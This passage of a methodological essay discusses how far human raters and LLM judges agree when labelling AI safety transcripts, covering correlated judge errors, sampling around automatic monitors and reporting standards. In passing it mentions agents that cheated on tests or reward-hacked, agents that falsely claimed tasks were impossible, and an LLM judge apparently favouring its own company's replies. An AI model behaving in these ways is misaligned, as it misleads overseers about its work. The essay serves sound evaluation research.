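The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, and raters within each group disagreed about the same sorts of posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. Many of the code-smell studies gave their raters a short definition or none, so those raters may also have been reporting personal opinions.

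Prescriptive labelling is easiest to justify when an organisation already has a policy to apply, such as a social media company's content moderation rules. A disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the team can correct either. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate-speech datasets need consistent labels, but that many use definitions so loose that raters' personal views can affect the labels.

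Prescriptive labelling has limits too. No guidelines cover every case, and *Hate Speech Criteria* points out that experts may disagree even in criminal law. Someone also has to choose the policy, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

Descriptive labelling suits questions about what people think. A developer who wants to know whether users will find a reply offensive learns little from raters trained to apply the developer's own definition. Reducing the answers to one label can also erase minority views. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a similar reason. The average of A's and C's scores represents a standard that neither holds. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach beforehand and keeping the ratings from each approach separate.

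Capturing a representative range of views can require dozens or hundreds of raters for each item. The ratings of three psychiatrists can show that views differ, but not how common each view is. When there is no correct label, it is also hard to tell a careless answer from a sincere minority view, and kappa measures at best how subjective the question is, not how well the raters worked.

Researchers can collect labels to record a range of views and then use them as if they followed a single policy. In *Code smell severity classification at class and method level*, Santos, Duarte and Choren call MLCQ descriptive because its labelling encouraged developers to use their own judgement. Madeyski and Lewowski used it to train detectors that give every developer the same answer. Because most classes had one reviewer per smell and there were no shared guidelines, the labels represent neither a range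 of views nor a single policy.

### Raters' backgrounds

Supporters of descriptive labelling often point to differences between groups of raters. Researchers can compare such groups using the DICES dataset. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of it has 990 conversations, 173 raters from the United States and India, and an average of about 72 answers per question.

An ordinary safety evaluation may have only three to five ratings per item, so its result could depend on which group the raters come from. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulates this with ratings of AI-generated images. Pools of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that other groups considered safe. White raters missed 17 cases of bias that non-White raters flagged. Gen Z raters flagged more bias than Millennials or Gen X, but ratings of explicit or violent images did not differ much by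 age.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of 107,620 comments that people had scored for toxicity. The raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the clearest statistical effects on the scores.

Other results give weaker support. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimates how ratings of harm vary with a rater's ethnicity, age, gender and the cultural region of their birth country. Only two of the 18 main estimates for these characteristics have intervals that exclude zero, little more than chance would produce. The type of conversation had a much clearer effect, with ratings about 6 points higher for conversations on controversial subjects (interval 5.2 to 6.9).

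However, many of the intervals for raters' backgrounds are too wide to rule out large differences. For example, the estimate for people born in Latin America is 8.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 18.1.

How much raters' backgrounds affect their judgments may depend on the subject. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful.

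Groups of raters can disagree because of misunderstanding rather than different values. Röttger and colleagues also cite research showing that non-Black raters are more likely to label African American English as toxic. Some of those raters may have misunderstood the dialect. If so, recording their verdicts as a valid perspective would preserve a mistake that better instructions could reduce.

### When training imposes a view

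Training removes an error if the rater would accept the correction by their own standards. The developers who had counted five parameters could see that there were six. A rater who missed "don't book anything yet" in the flight transcript would probably change their verdict after seeing it, without changing any belief about how agents should behave.

If the rubric is vague, training can settle questions that the rubric left open. For example, a team might tell raters that a saved card does not count as permission to buy. Neither reading was wrong before, so the team is adding a rule rather than correcting an error. This is reasonable as long as the team publishes the rule with its results. Training can also set a threshold. The students in the fourth God Class experiment probably moved towards a common cut-off that the researchers had chosen.

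Training can raise agreement even among raters with different values by persuading them to set their own views aside. The detailed hate-speech guidelines may have worked this way. To check, a team could ask raters after training whether each item breaks the rubric and whether they personally consider it unsafe. If only the answers to the first question converge, the raters have learned to apply a policy that some of them disagree with. If both converge, the training may have corrected mistakes, or some raters may have deferred to a confident colleague. Asking raters privately for their reasons would help separate these explanations.

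A team could train all three psychiatrists to apply C's rule about disclaimers. They would probably agree closely, because it is easy to check whether a reply contains a disclaimer. The team could then report how many replies lacked one, but it could not claim that all three psychiatrists considered those replies inadequate, because A might still think they were fine.

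## Does agreement show that the verdicts are right?

Three of the six smell-detection tools that Alkharabsheh and colleagues compared gave almost the same results, probably because they have a common origin. A research group in Timișoara, Romania, made iPlasma, and a company that grew out of the group later used iPlasma's techniques to make inCode and inFusion. Among the 533 classes of Lucene, inCode and inFusion flagged exactly the same classes for both God Class and Feature Envy, and iPlasma flagged almost the same ones. The published kappa is 1 for all three pairs, but it can't be exactly 1 for the two pairs that include iPlasma, because iPlasma flagged a different number of classes.

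The other three tools, JDeodorant, Together and JSmellSensor, showed no significant agreement with one another (p = 0.782 for God Class and 0.95 for Feature Envy). Even these tools were not fully independent, because Alkharabsheh and colleagues had trained JSmellSensor partly on JDeodorant's results.

iPlasma, inCode and inFusion use the same method, so if a team accepted any class that at least three of the six tools flagged, that one method could decide most cases by itself. For a second comparison, the researchers kept only iPlasma from that family and ran it with four other tools on 12,587 classes. Twenty-four classes were flagged by all five tools, and 1,418 by only one.

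Human raters who train together can have the same problem. If their trainer believes that an agent does no harm by just reading files, the whole group may pass an agent that opens a user's private messages. Their kappa would be high. A second rater from the same group would catch lapses of attention but not the trainer's mistake.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

LLM judges can have common origins too. *JABER* (2026) lists shared model families, training data, prompts and grading criteria as reasons they might make similar errors. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

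Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine real ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

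Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided people. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers.

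Models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found that the strongest models shared errors about as much across companies as within one. Their three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of automatic judge.

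When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to the panel, they got more independent evidence but not always better verdicts. On general questions, a panel of six strong models and five weaker ones was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On safety questions, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

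Shared errors can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent produced a significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where a test based on the 100 pairs did not.

People's errors overlap as well. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

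### Three doctors and four lenient judges

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, compared LLM judges with doctors on whether AI replies were safe. Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four AI models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident answer that treated the message as complete counted as unsafe.

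The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, and two independent clinicians, whom the paper calls O and G, judged 50 of them. These three did not know which model had written each reply or what the LLM judges had decided.

| Rater | Share of the 50 replies approved |
|---|---|
| Clinician O | 0.52 |
| Afrasyab | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.66 |
| Clinician G | 0.70 |
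| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 |

Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 for the three doctors, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.79, and 0.65 for the four LLM judges on the larger set. The doctors put the share of unsafe replies at 30% to 48% and the LLM judges put it at 16% to 34%, so the similar kappas do not show that either group could replace the other.

The doctors' kappa also doesn't show how they differed. Afrasyab and O agreed on 47 of the 50 replies, but the two independent clinicians, O and G, agreed on only 37, with a kappa of 0.47. Their approval rates imply that G approved 11 replies that O rejected and O approved two that G rejected, so G seems to have had a lower threshold.

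All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient than O. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G, and Grok was slightly stricter than G. So these judges were lenient by the standards of the stricter doctors, but not by every doctor's.

The doctors may have been wrong too. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies and found that 14 could still be answered after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks. A confident reply may be reasonable in such cases, and the lenient judges may have been right to approve it. However, the gap between the judges and the doctors' majority verdict was wider (0.29 instead of 0.21) on the replies where important clinical information was missing. This supports the doctors, though it depends on Afrasyab's reading of the prompts.

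Adding more LLM judges did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to the doctors':

| Rule for approving a reply | Replies approved that O rejected (out of 24) | Kappa with O | Kappa with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 approves | 17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 approves | 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four approve | 16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 12 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

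These judges mostly erred in the same direction, so a vote is less likely to cancel out their errors than if they had erred separately. If approval needs only two votes, two lenient judges are enough to pass an unsafe reply. Requiring all four votes gave the highest kappa with O, probably because it is stricter. Under that rule 31 replies were approved, while O approved 26 and GPT-5.5 alone approved 42. The rule agreed with G, who approved 35, no better than GPT-5.5 alone did. Afrasyab calls this analysis exploratory, and with 50 replies the intervals overlap widely. Still, O rejected eight of the 31 replies that all four judges had approved, or about one in four.

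There was also some sign that models favoured their own company's replies. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all the models, and allowing for this reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to about 11. With only 50 replies from GPT-5.5, that gap is too small to be conclusive, although the pattern across all four models was statistically significant. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it had the second-lowest rate of unsafe replies (14%), but the other three judges put its rate at 30%, which moved it to third.

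### A comparison that flatters the judge

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by comparing how often it matches the human consensus with how often two people match each other. A higher figure for the judge doesn't show that it is better than a person, because the consensus is easier to match than another individual's verdicts. Combining several people's verdicts removes some of their mistakes.

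Suppose each rater is independently right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The majority of three such raters is right more often than any one of them:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A fourth rater who is exactly as good as the others will match that majority about 88% of the time:

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.878

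If the fourth rater is an LLM judge, a paper could report that it agrees with the majority of human raters 88% of the time, while people agree with each other only 82% of the time. The judge would seem six points better than a person despite being no more accurate. A judge that was right only 84% of the time would still match the majority on 82% of items, and so seem as good as a person.

Comparing each person with the consensus doesn't fix this if the consensus includes that person's own vote. In the same example, each of the three raters matches the majority 91% of the time, because each helped to decide it. The judge matches it 88% of the time, so it seems worse than the raters although it is just as accurate.

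One fair method is to compare the judge with individual people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for 90 chatbot replies that might have broken a rule. The LLM judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Another is to leave out one person and compare both that person and the judge with everyone else. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) did this with four people who labelled the stance of 40 statements. The model was closer to the other three people's average in 36 of 160 comparisons, the left-out person was closer in 10, and the rest were ties. So a model can come closer to the consensus than a typical person does, even in a fair comparison.

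In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers in eight Indian languages, the choice of method reversed the comparison between LLM judges and human raters. When rating whether an answer met the requirements of its task, the judges had an average correlation of 0.519 with the mean of three human raters. Individual raters had a correlation of 0.474 with each other, so the judges seemed to be ahead. But the judges' correlation with individual raters was only 0.418, and they also trailed when the researchers compared a judge and one human rater against the same two remaining raters.

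Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger gap on more subjective questions. When rating whether the language of an answer was acceptable, judges correlated with one another about as well as people did (0.356 and 0.357), but their correlation with people was only 0.207. Agreement among the judges was therefore a poor guide to their agreement with people.

An unfair comparison sometimes explains only part of a judge's lead over human raters. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between its judge and the average of 16 experts, and 0.158 between pairs of experts. If the experts were all equally good, another one like them would correlate with the average at roughly 0.34. The judge's lead over that figure is much smaller than the published one, but the judge still seems to have matched the average better than a typical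 expert would.

Cui and colleagues make the same unequal comparison in their benchmark for robots. The best judge, GPT-5, matched the experts' consensus on 93.7% of the responses to single images, while the experts had matched each other on 99.0%. The difference in targets hardly matters here because the experts initially disagreed on only three of these 300 responses. Comparing GPT-5 with either expert instead of the consensus could therefore change its score by at most one percentage point. The consensus should also have been easier to match than a single expert, but GPT-5 still scored lower than the experts.

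GPT-5 wasn't especially lenient there either. It passed seven responses that the experts had failed, and failed 12 that they had passed. But the experts and GPT-5 relied on the same reference answers, so a mistake in a reference answer could have led them all to the same wrong verdict.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates from the ratings alone. Their model treats the correct verdict on each item as unknown. Each rater has a table of error rates, such as how often that rater calls an unsafe transcript safe and how often they call a safe one unsafe. A program starts with provisional verdicts, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate the tables. It then revises the verdicts, using the tables to give reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the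 estimates stop changing.

Three raters are enough to show why this can work. Suppose half the transcripts are unsafe and each rater makes mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe ones. If Rater A is right with probability a and Rater B with probability b, and their errors are independent, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Say A and B agree on 82% of transcripts, while C agrees with each of them on 74%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.64 for A and B, and 0.48 for each pair that includes C. Multiplying the values for A's two pairs and dividing by the value for B and C gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.48/0.48 = 0.64, where a is the share of transcripts A judges correctly. If the raters do better than chance, A must be right 90% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, gives 90% for B and 80% for C.

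This works only if the raters' errors are independent once the correct verdict is fixed. The second column below shows what could be true if A and B had learned the same mistaken rule:

| | Independent errors | A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 90% | 75% |
| B is right | 90% | 75% |
| C is right | 80% | 98% |
| A and B are both wrong | 1% | 16% |
| A and B agree | 82% | 82% |
| C agrees with A, and with B | 74% | 74% |
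| All three agree | 65% | 65% |

Each pattern of votes is as common in one case as in the other, so collecting more votes from these raters would not help to tell the two cases apart. Dawid and Skene's method would give the first column both times. In the second case, it would weight A and B heavily and give the least weight to C, who is almost always right.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a three-judge example in which a method that assumes the judges' errors are independent picks the wrong label with near certainty, even though it has the correct error rates for each judge. They propose models that allow for shared errors, and report better results on three real datasets. But such models still need assumptions about how the errors are related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*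 (2026) explains that without such assumptions, LLM judges' votes can at best narrow the answer to a range.

Shared errors can come from the transcripts as well as from training. Some transcripts may mislead almost everyone, including raters who have never met. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model doesn't include the difficulty of individual items.

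With real LLM judges, the method seems about as accurate as a simple majority vote. In Kohli's study, it was right on 70.7% of the items in the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. On a dataset about choosing the more likely explanation, it was right on 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

### Known answers, outcomes and evidence

The team needs information from outside the votes to tell the two columns apart. One source is a set of planted cases, transcripts whose correct verdict the team already knows. For example, the team could edit a harmless transcript so that the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger after the user has forbidden it. On 100 planted transcripts, A and B would both be wrong on about one if the first column were correct, and on about 16 if the second were. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to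 measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. Their methods needed about 100 examples.

The planted set also needs harmless transcripts that look alarming, or a rater who flags everything would get a perfect score. The set's main weakness is that invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones. The planted answers also need checking, because in an earlier study the engineers who reviewed artificial reward hacks rejected about a fifth of the transcripts. When raters disagree because of their values, there may be no known answer to plant.

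Later outcomes can sometimes show whether a verdict was right. A developer can see whether a supposed God Class causes trouble when someone changes it, and an evaluator can check whether the backup that an agent deleted was the only copy. Afrasyab's experiment would allow a similar test, because the deleted half of each message still exists. A doctor could read the full message and see whether the confident reply was wrong or dangerous for that patient.

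Outcomes can mislead, though, because a guess about missing facts can happen to be right and a careful decision can turn out badly. Waiting for an outcome also doesn't help if the outcome is the harm the evaluation was meant to prevent.

Expert reviewers can also check each verdict against the evidence instead of against another rater's verdict. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) did this with annotations in which people and models had marked faulty passages in texts. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of a sample of human ones to be correct. But only 24% of the characters in the models' correct annotations overlapped with human annotations. Scoring the models by their overlap with people would have counted many correct annotations as mistakes, so low agreement doesn't prove that verdicts are wrong either.

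A review of whether verdicts are right has to include cases on which everyone agreed. When Cui and colleagues prepared their reference answers, a human expert and a language model separately checked 1,697 drafts. Experts then re-examined the 152 drafts that the two had disagreed about or had both marked wrong, but not the 1,545 that both had accepted. Three other experts later labelled 320 of the finished items without seeing the reference answers, and their majority label differed from the reference on 6% of the single images and 8% of the sequences. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, but re-examining only the disputed and rejected drafts could not have revealed a mistake that the first expert and the model had both accepted.

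## How should a safety team check agreement on its transcripts?

Suppose a safety team has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent doing office work and wants to publish the share in which the agent did something its user had not permitted. The team should first settle the question and the rubric, then have people rate a sample separately, calculate how much they agree, and only then discuss their disagreements. Doing these steps in a different order can make the agreement look better than it was.

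### Fixing the question and the rubric

The team should measure agreement between raters on whatever its published figure counts, whether that is single actions, replies or whole transcripts. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), LLM judges made several decisions about each response, and a program combined them into one label. That label could be wrong even if most of the decisions were right, so the researchers had people check the final labels, on which the main results depended.

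Raters also need to see enough of the transcript, and an excerpt should at least come with the user's instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people exploring transcripts can often learn more from the five turns before and after an interesting moment than from reading everything. That works for exploration, but a rater who saw only those turns of the flight-booking transcript could miss the instruction "don't booking anything yet" near the start.

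Next, the team should try out the rubric on a few dozen transcripts, ask the raters for their reasons and rewrite any criterion that the raters interpreted differently. These transcripts should not count towards the result, because the raters have already discussed the answers. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators judged which of two versions of a text a careful reader should prefer. They practised on shared items, discussed them and discarded them before the real labelling began.

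Dubois and colleagues do not quite follow this rule in their worked example. They compared a program for detecting refusals with a researcher's labels and noticed that some agents gave up by claiming a task was impossible. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and retested the program against the same labels. The second score is probably too favourable, because the new wording came from the transcripts used to test it.

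A pilot won't find every gap in the instructions. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, one annotator consistently read a boundary differently from the others, and the instructions did not specify which reading was correct. The researchers added a rule to the instructions but reported the affected results as not measurable, instead of deciding afterwards which reading should count.

### Hiding what could sway a rater

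A rater who knows that a transcript comes from the company's newest model may expect good behaviour, and one who sees a colleague's verdict may go along with it. Tang and colleagues hid both kinds of information from their raters, along with the reference labels. They also let the raters mark outputs as ambiguous, so the third expert, who settled disputes, had a list of doubtful cases.

In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of small AI models that help people spot anomalies, five experts checked an LLM judge's grades for 370 answers. They saw each grade with the judge's explanation, and agreed 93.8% of the time. The experts therefore found most of the grades acceptable, but they might not have given the same grades themselves, because the judge's explanations could have persuaded them.

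The researchers chose this method because scoring answers from scratch is tiring, and they thought a smaller sample would not be meaningful. But with 100 blind grades, they could have measured agreement of about 93% to within five percentage points, and the result would have been easier to interpret.

Dubois and colleagues advise shuffling the items and not telling raters what result the researchers expect. The team should also mix transcripts that a monitor has flagged with ones it hasn't flagged, so that raters can't guess from the selection what they are supposed to find.

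A safety team needs at least two people to rate the same transcripts, but the second person can rate just a sample. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of these once, without seeing any other labels. On one fine-grained question, the LLM judge's kappa with the first expert was only 0.52. Kappa between the two experts was similar, at 0.54, so the question seems to have been hard for everyone, and without the second expert's labels readers might have blamed the judge for the low agreement.

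### How many transcripts to read

If 5% of the transcripts are unsafe, a random sample of 50 will contain 2.5 unsafe ones on average, and has about an 8% chance of containing none. The raters could agree on nearly every transcript in it without showing whether they recognise the same violations. A random sample with 50 unsafe transcripts would need about 1,000 transcripts in total, which would take each rater more than 650 hours to read at forty minutes per transcript. Even then, if a second rater confirms 40 out of 50 flags, the true confirmation rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

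Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question. Their example uses a quarter of the transcripts, but a fixed share is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on how many unsafe transcripts the sample contains. A quarter of 200 transcripts is 50, which is too few, and a quarter of 100,000 is 25,000, which is more than a team needs to read.

A method that takes less work is to read more of the transcripts that are likely to be unsafe. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. They add that people should check a sample of the transcripts that an automatic detector did not flag, because otherwise they won't find the cases it missed.

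Suppose an automatic monitor flags 1,000 of the team's 10,000 transcripts. The team draws 200 at random from the flagged group and 200 from the rest, and two raters read all 400:

| | Monitor flagged | Monitor passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the full set | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Transcripts read | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each transcript read | 5 | 45 |
| Both raters say unsafe | 70 | 1 |
| Only Rater A says unsafe | 10 | 2 |
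| Only Rater B says unsafe | 10 | 2 |
| Both say safe | 110 | 195 |

Rater A called 83 of the 400 transcripts unsafe, or 21%, but this is not an estimate for the full set, because the team deliberately chose suspicious transcripts. Each flagged transcript that the raters read stands for five in the full set, and each passed one stands for 45. The weighted estimate is therefore:

(80 × 5 + 3 × 45) / 10,000 = 5.35%

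Agreement needs to be calculated with the same weights. After weighting, both raters flag an estimated 395 transcripts and disagree on an estimated 280, which lowers positive agreement from 0.86 to 0.74 and kappa from 0.82 to 0.72.

Rater A would have flagged only about 21 transcripts in a random sample of 400, instead of 83. With the sample used here, though, a few transcripts strongly affect the estimates. The four disagreements in the passed group account for 180 of the estimated 280 disagreements, and one more there would lower positive agreement to 0.71.

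If the team only wanted to estimate the unsafe rate, the most efficient split would be about 125 flagged transcripts and 275 passed ones. This makes each group's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts (1,000 × 0.49 for flagged transcripts and 9,000 × 0.12 for passed ones). Reading more flagged transcripts makes sense when the team mainly wants to know whether its raters recognise the same violations.

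### Transcripts that share a prompt

Evaluators often run an agent several times on the same task. If the task's instructions are confusing, they may divide the raters on every one of those transcripts, so ten transcripts from one task are worth fewer than ten from different tasks. The adjustment has the same form as Kohli's formula for LLM judges that make the same mistakes:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

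Here n is the number of transcripts, m is the number per prompt, and r is the correlation between disagreements on transcripts with the same prompt. With 400 transcripts from 40 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 400/5.5, or about 73. If the raters agree on 92% of the transcripts, the margin of error is 6.2 percentage points instead of the 2.7 that the usual formula gives.

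The team can resample instead of estimating r. A program draws 40 prompts at random from the 40, allowing repeats, takes all the transcripts for each prompt it draws, and calculates kappa. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the kappa values is the confidence interval. Tang and colleagues clustered their intervals by case in this way because different agents had faced the same risky moments.

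NIST, the US standards agency, describes a more elaborate method for analysing benchmark scores: a type of regression called a generalised linear mixed model. With data from 22 AI models, the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Calculating agreement before discussing it

Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026), in *Smells Depend on the Context*, report their raters' agreement before and after a discussion. They interviewed 26 software practitioners about 31 "smells" in issue trackers, the systems in which teams record bugs and planned work. Two researchers separately coded the answers as "yes", "no", "depends" or "no answer". They agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61, and on 100% after "a correction and alignment session".

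Only the first figure, from before discussion, shows how often two people agree when they apply the categories separately. Any two people who discuss every disagreement until they settle it will reach 100%, however vague the categories are. Montgomery and colleagues were right to publish both figures. A safety team that published only the second would hide that its raters had initially disagreed on about a quarter of the labels.

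Repeating the labelling until raters agree can be subtly misleading. In *Machine Learning-Based Test Smell Detection*, Pontillo, Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues (2022) planned to label smells in 12,550 software tests. Two inspectors would separately label 1,255 of them and calculate Cohen's kappa. They would repeat this on new subsets until agreement was strong, then divide the remaining tests between them.

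This is a sensible way to train raters, and using new subsets means they can't just remember the answers. But if a team reports only the last round, the result may be due to luck. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of transcripts in the long run and stop once they agree on at least 90% of a set of 50. They have a 22% chance of passing on any one set and a 63% chance of passing within four, without improving. Luck would matter much less with subsets of 1,255, but few safety teams could rate that many long transcripts in each round. Teams should report every round, then measure agreement on one more new set after the raters have passed and publish that result whatever it is.

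If the inspectors had passed in the first round, the last step of the plan would have left 11,295 tests, or 90% of the dataset, with a label from only one person, so nobody would have noticed if one inspector gradually became stricter. A safety team can guard against this by giving both raters some of the same transcripts in every batch. Pontillo and colleagues also planned to have 200 outside developers check 628 of the tests, which could reveal habits that the two inspectors shared.

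### Turning the votes into a rate

Once the team has calculated agreement, it can settle the disputed transcripts, but it should keep the original votes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that evaluators usually reduce several human ratings to a single "gold" label, although the criteria may allow more than one reading of many items. The label alone doesn't show which items are ambiguous. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses and the majority decided. They were unanimous on 88.3%, so the final labels omit a dissenting vote on the other 117 responses.

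The team then needs a rule for combining the votes. In the earlier example with rare unsafe cases, both raters flagged one of 100 transcripts, and each flagged four more that the other did not. The unsafe rate is 1% if both must flag a transcript, 5% if the team follows one named rater, and 9% if either flag is enough.

The rule for combining two raters' flags can change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose both raters flag 1% of the first agent's transcripts, and at least one rater flags 9%. For the second agent, the figures are 3% and 5%. The second agent looks worse if both raters must flag a transcript for it to count, but better if one flag is enough.

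Counting a transcript as unsafe only if both raters flagged it would produce the lowest unsafe rate, though teams sometimes describe this stricter rule as cautious. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of refining scientific hypotheses, counts an error only if both human raters flagged it and calls this a "conservative" reference, which it is in the sense that it counts fewer errors.

The best rule for combining the ratings depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 transcripts are unsafe and three raters read them all. Each rater catches 80% of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent. The team could also ask an expert, who catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%, to decide whenever the raters disagree.

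| Rule | Unsafe transcripts missed | False alarms | Published unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag is enough | 4 | 1,355 | 18.5% |
| Majority vote | 52 | 69 | 5.2% |
| Expert decides split votes | 16 | 15 | 5.0% |
| All three must flag | 244 | 1 | 2.6% |

Counting a transcript as unsafe if any rater flags it catches 48 more unsafe transcripts than a majority vote, but adds 1,286 false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing one unsafe transcript is worse than about 27 false alarms. That may well be true when a false alarm only means a second reading and a missed case could let an agent leak customers' data. But the rule is a poor way to calculate a published rate of unsafe transcripts, because almost three quarters of the transcripts it flags are safe.

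The majority vote comes close to the true rate of 5% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The expert makes fewer errors of both kinds, but has to read about 1,590 transcripts, which would take more than 1,000 hours at forty minutes each. The team should also send the expert some transcripts on which the raters agreed unanimously, in case they all made the same mistake.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, and that a single decision maker can have too much influence. Keeping each rater's vote reduces both problems, since readers can apply another rule for combining them.

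### What STREAM asks about graders

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts and settled on 28 criteria. A developer's report can earn full credit, half credit or nothing for each. Several of the criteria concern the people or models that grade open-ended answers:

| Subject | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
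|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Grading process | A summary of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | The number of graders per item and how the evaluators settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic is suitable |
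| Checks on an LLM judge | Whether the evaluators compared it with human experts, another automatic grader or neither | A statistic and the part of the test it covers, or a reason for not checking |

These requirements would improve many of the studies in the earlier sections, but the one on human agreement is weak. A developer gets half credit for writing that agreement was high, without giving a number. Full credit requires only one statistic, which can be calculated after the graders have discussed their verdicts and reported without the share of each verdict. For LLM judges, STREAM accepts a rank correlation, which would not reveal that a judge was consistently more lenient than people.

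STREAM also includes examples of good answers. In one, three graders gave different scores on 23% of questions and discussed each of these for 15 minutes. They excluded any question they still disagreed on, which removed 7% of the responses. The account is clear, but a safety team should be wary of excluding disputed transcripts in the same way. If it rated 1,000 transcripts, dropped 70 that divided the raters and found that 50 of the other 930 were unsafe, it would report a rate of 5.4%, although the rate in the full sample could be anything from 5% to 12%.

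The standard measures how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for one kind of chemical and biological test but expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity.

### What the institutes advise

The guide by Dubois and colleagues is the closest thing to official advice on reading transcripts. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the independent evaluator METR and other organisations. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons from its own research, which included finding agents that cheated on tests.

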